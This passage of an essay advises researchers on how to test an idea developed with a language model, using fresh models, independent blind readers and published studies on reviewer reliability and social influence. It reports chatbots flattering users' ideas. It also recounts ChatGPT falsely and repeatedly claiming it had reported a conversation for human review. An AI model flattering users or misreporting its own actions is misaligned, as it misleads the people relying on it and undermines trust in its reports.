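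University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* notes that when one person draws another into a delusion, the delusion often ends only once the second person is away from the first. A curator isn't deluded, but similar distance may help her. It seems wise for her to close the tree before she asks outside readers about her idea, and to keep it closed until they have answered.

### A fresh model as the reader

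A chatbot helped Brooks where his brother couldn't, so a curator might reasonably start with one. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a post by eggsyntax on the forum LessWrong, gives instructions for this. The researcher opens a new account, or turns off every memory feature, and attaches a document that describes the idea without presenting it as hers. She asks how valid and how new the idea is, and asks the model to consider several hypotheses and give a probability for each. She decides beforehand how much weight to give the answer.

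eggsyntax warns against taking a critical answer back to the model that helped with the idea, since a model that has fooled someone once will probably do it again. A long discussion with the new model carries the same risk, because it will pick up what she wants to hear. Brooks ignored the first warning, before anyone had written it, and came out well. But he had also shown Gemini's earlier praise to ChatGPT, which agreed with every word.

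An older LessWrong post, *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), gives a much less favorable view of models as judges. It argues that a model will call almost anything coherent "good", and that telling it to be brutally honest only makes it harsh about everything. Constant criticism is no more useful than constant praise, because neither depends on the idea. The post recommends writing the idea in a few sentences, without any help, and showing it to other people.

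Tests that readers reported in the comments on eggsyntax's post partly support both views. One reader submitted a deliberately crankish essay claiming that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro flattered it, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1's assessment came closest to the reader's own. eggsyntax told another commenter that Gemini, the chatbot family that had rescued Brooks, was due to come off the list of recommended models because it slipped into flattery even with the careful prompt. Another reader had GPT-5 Pro compare a long machine-written document, which he called slop, with several well-known essays. The model ranked the document first, but with a different prompt it classed the same document as the work of a crank.

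These are single trials of models from 2025, and newer models may do better or worse. A curator can test the model she uses as a judge. She writes up ten ideas from her field that later held up and ten that failed, all in the same plain style, and asks for a verdict on each in a separate chat. If the model endorses nine of the good ideas and eight of the bad ones, it endorses good ideas only about 1.1 times as often as bad ones, and she can ignore its endorsement. The ideas need to be obscure, or the verdicts may reflect training data about how they turned out.

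One commenter thought it better to engage with a model's arguments than to decide in advance how much weight to give its verdict. eggsyntax answered that without some commitment, it is too easy to dismiss whatever one doesn't want to hear. Both can be right, since the curator can commit to a rule for the verdict and still check the model's objections where possible.

### What happens when someone tries the idea

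Even a good human reader can overrate an idea when the idea is all they see. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang measured this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). In an earlier experiment, specialists in language technology rated research ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had produced them, and they judged the model's ideas more novel. The program had written thousands of candidates and ranked them, and the specialists saw only those at the top of the list.

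For the new study, 43 researchers were each randomly assigned one of the ideas, spent more than 100 hours carrying it out, and wrote a short paper. Other specialists then rated the papers blind. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and likely effectiveness, and the lead that the model's ideas had held earlier disappeared.

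Si and colleagues' result is closer to a curator's situation than most of the evidence, because it concerns generated ideas that had already been selected for seeming good. Blind, disinterested experts overrated these ideas, and the weaknesses became apparent when researchers carried out the projects. Some of the drop in ratings may be regression to the mean, since ideas that start with higher ratings have further to fall, and 43 projects is a small sample. But the result still gives a curator reason to be cautious when her colleagues like her theory, since the study's first readers also liked ideas that did worse once they were carried out.

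Readers who have worked on the same question may notice more. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a rate, and people who have their own answer to a question are not neutral judges of someone else's. Still, working code would probably have impressed a reader who knew less. For the theory about lost records, someone who has wound up fifty bankrupt firms is a better reviewer than a clever friend.

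### How far to trust one verdict

Organisers of the machine learning conference NeurIPS have twice measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. In 2014 they sent 166 submissions, a tenth of the total, to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of them (26%). If both committees had accepted papers at random, at roughly the conference's usual rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. More than half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%.

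Each of those verdicts came from several reviewers and a chair who had read a full paper, including its results. A single colleague who reads one paragraph will probably be even less consistent.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared the reviewers' scores with how often the papers were cited. The scores had no relation to citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with higher scores tended to be cited more. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but if the pattern also holds for ideas, a curator should take a colleague's rejection of an idea more seriously than his approval.

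### Asking readers separately

Several readers are better than one if each makes his own judgement. In the earlier example, one colleague's endorsement had a ratio of 1.75. Five such independent endorsements have a combined ratio of about 16. If the first colleague endorses the idea in a meeting and the other four simply go along with him, the curator has five endorsements, but their combined ratio is still 1.75.

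For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Swiss geography and crime, and had them answer each one five times. Between rounds, some students learned what others had estimated. These students' answers moved closer together and their confidence rose, but the group's average didn't become more accurate.

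Simon Farrell objected that the same data show a benefit. After seeing other people's estimates, the typical individual's answer was nearer the truth, because the worst guesses moved towards the middle. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola later found that even the group's average can improve, provided no member has much more influence than the rest.

The critics are right that talk can help people. But a curator needs to find out how many readers would reach this opinion without help, rather than help each reader form the best possible one, and she can't recover that number once they have talked. Her group also has a central figure, the curator herself. So the readers should answer separately first, and they can meet afterwards.

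### Readers whom the text persuades

The session can still influence an outside reader if the curator sends him its output. In each of ten rounds, she chose the most convincing of four paragraphs, so the two finished pages are about the most persuasive case for her theory that she and the model could produce.

Adler's experience suggests that expertise offers limited protection. After Brooks realised what had happened, ChatGPT repeatedly assured him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew that the chatbot could not do this. Yet he told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that when he read the transcript, the text was so convincing and adamant that he wondered whether he was mistaken. He resolved the doubt by asking the company, which confirmed that the claim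 was false.

Experiments on persuasion suggest the same. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Those systems were set the task of persuading, whereas a base model continuing an essay is not, and a static page can't answer a reader's doubts. But a curator who selects for conviction supplies some of that aim, and these results give no reason to think her colleagues would be immune.

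Friends may share the researcher's assumptions, as a selector might, and they may also want to be kind. Brooks's four friends had no reason to spoil his excitement. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* and eggsyntax both discuss flattery as a fault of machines, but eggsyntax's suggestion of not telling the machine whose idea it is should work on people too.

### Going from reader to reader

A curator who gets a discouraging answer can ask someone else. She may have decent reasons to do so, such as that the first colleague was busy or the second misunderstood, and she will naturally try to explain the idea better the next time. If the third colleague likes the idea, she will remember him as the one who understood it.

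In the same example, a refusal has a ratio of 0.5, because a colleague turns down a true idea 30% of the time and a false one 60% of the time. Two refusals followed by an endorsement have a combined ratio of 0.44, so the evidence is against her theory even though she feels that somebody has finally confirmed it. If she mentions only the third colleague, she is selecting among people's responses as janus selected among continuations.

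### A handover

The remedy is to choose the readers, and decide what they will see, before any of them answers. The researcher lists five people. One has liquidated bankrupt firms, one is the accountant who blames a lack of money, and at most two have worked with her. She sends the list to an assistant, who will collect the replies, and adds nobody later.

Then she writes down the claim from memory, a day or more after the session, with the tree closed. She leaves out the model's examples and any name the model gave the phenomenon. This is harder than it sounds, and sometimes no further test is needed, because a theory that filled two pages may have no content that can be stated in a sentence. Hers began as "organisations fail mainly because they stop writing things down". To make it falsifiable, she has to decide what "mainly" means and how long before the collapse the writing must have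 stopped.

She sends it with two rival claims in the same form, so that the readers don't know which one is hers:

> Imagine a comparison of 100 firms that failed with 100 similar firms that survived. Here are three separate claims about what most of the failed firms, but few of the survivors, had been doing or had done at least two years earlier: (A) they had stopped updating their written procedures; (B) they had come to depend on a single customer; (C) they had been selling below cost. How likely is each claim to be true, from 0 to 100? What result would you predict for each, and why? Have you met the claim before, and did it hold up? Please don't discuss this with anyone until you have replied.

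The scores for the rival claims also show how generous each reader is. If a reader gives all three claims 70, his score for hers doesn't show that he finds it more plausible than the others. If he gives hers 70 and the others 30, he seems to find it more plausible, though perhaps only because he has heard it at the same conferences as she has. Asking readers whether they have met the claim before can save her a lot of work, since one may know of a study that has already settled it.

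Readers who see only a one-sentence claim will tend to reject some good ideas, because a surprising theory may need an argument before anybody would believe it. After the first replies are in, the researcher can send a page of argument, again in her own words, and ask for a second set of numbers. The assistant keeps both sets. If the average for her claim goes from 30 to 65, the argument caused the increase, and she should be able to tell from the readers' comments whether it gave them a fact they hadn't known or only a good story.

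She publishes the idea with every verdict, refusal and non-reply. Suppose that three of the five readers endorse the claim and two reject it. If they judged independently, the likelihood ratio is about 1.34, which would raise her confidence in the claim from 50% to 57%. A sixth verdict could raise it to 70% or lower it to 40%, so a panel this small provides little evidence. But she can use the five predictions to decide what to look for in the bankruptcy files, and a week spent there would probably teach her more than another round of opinions.
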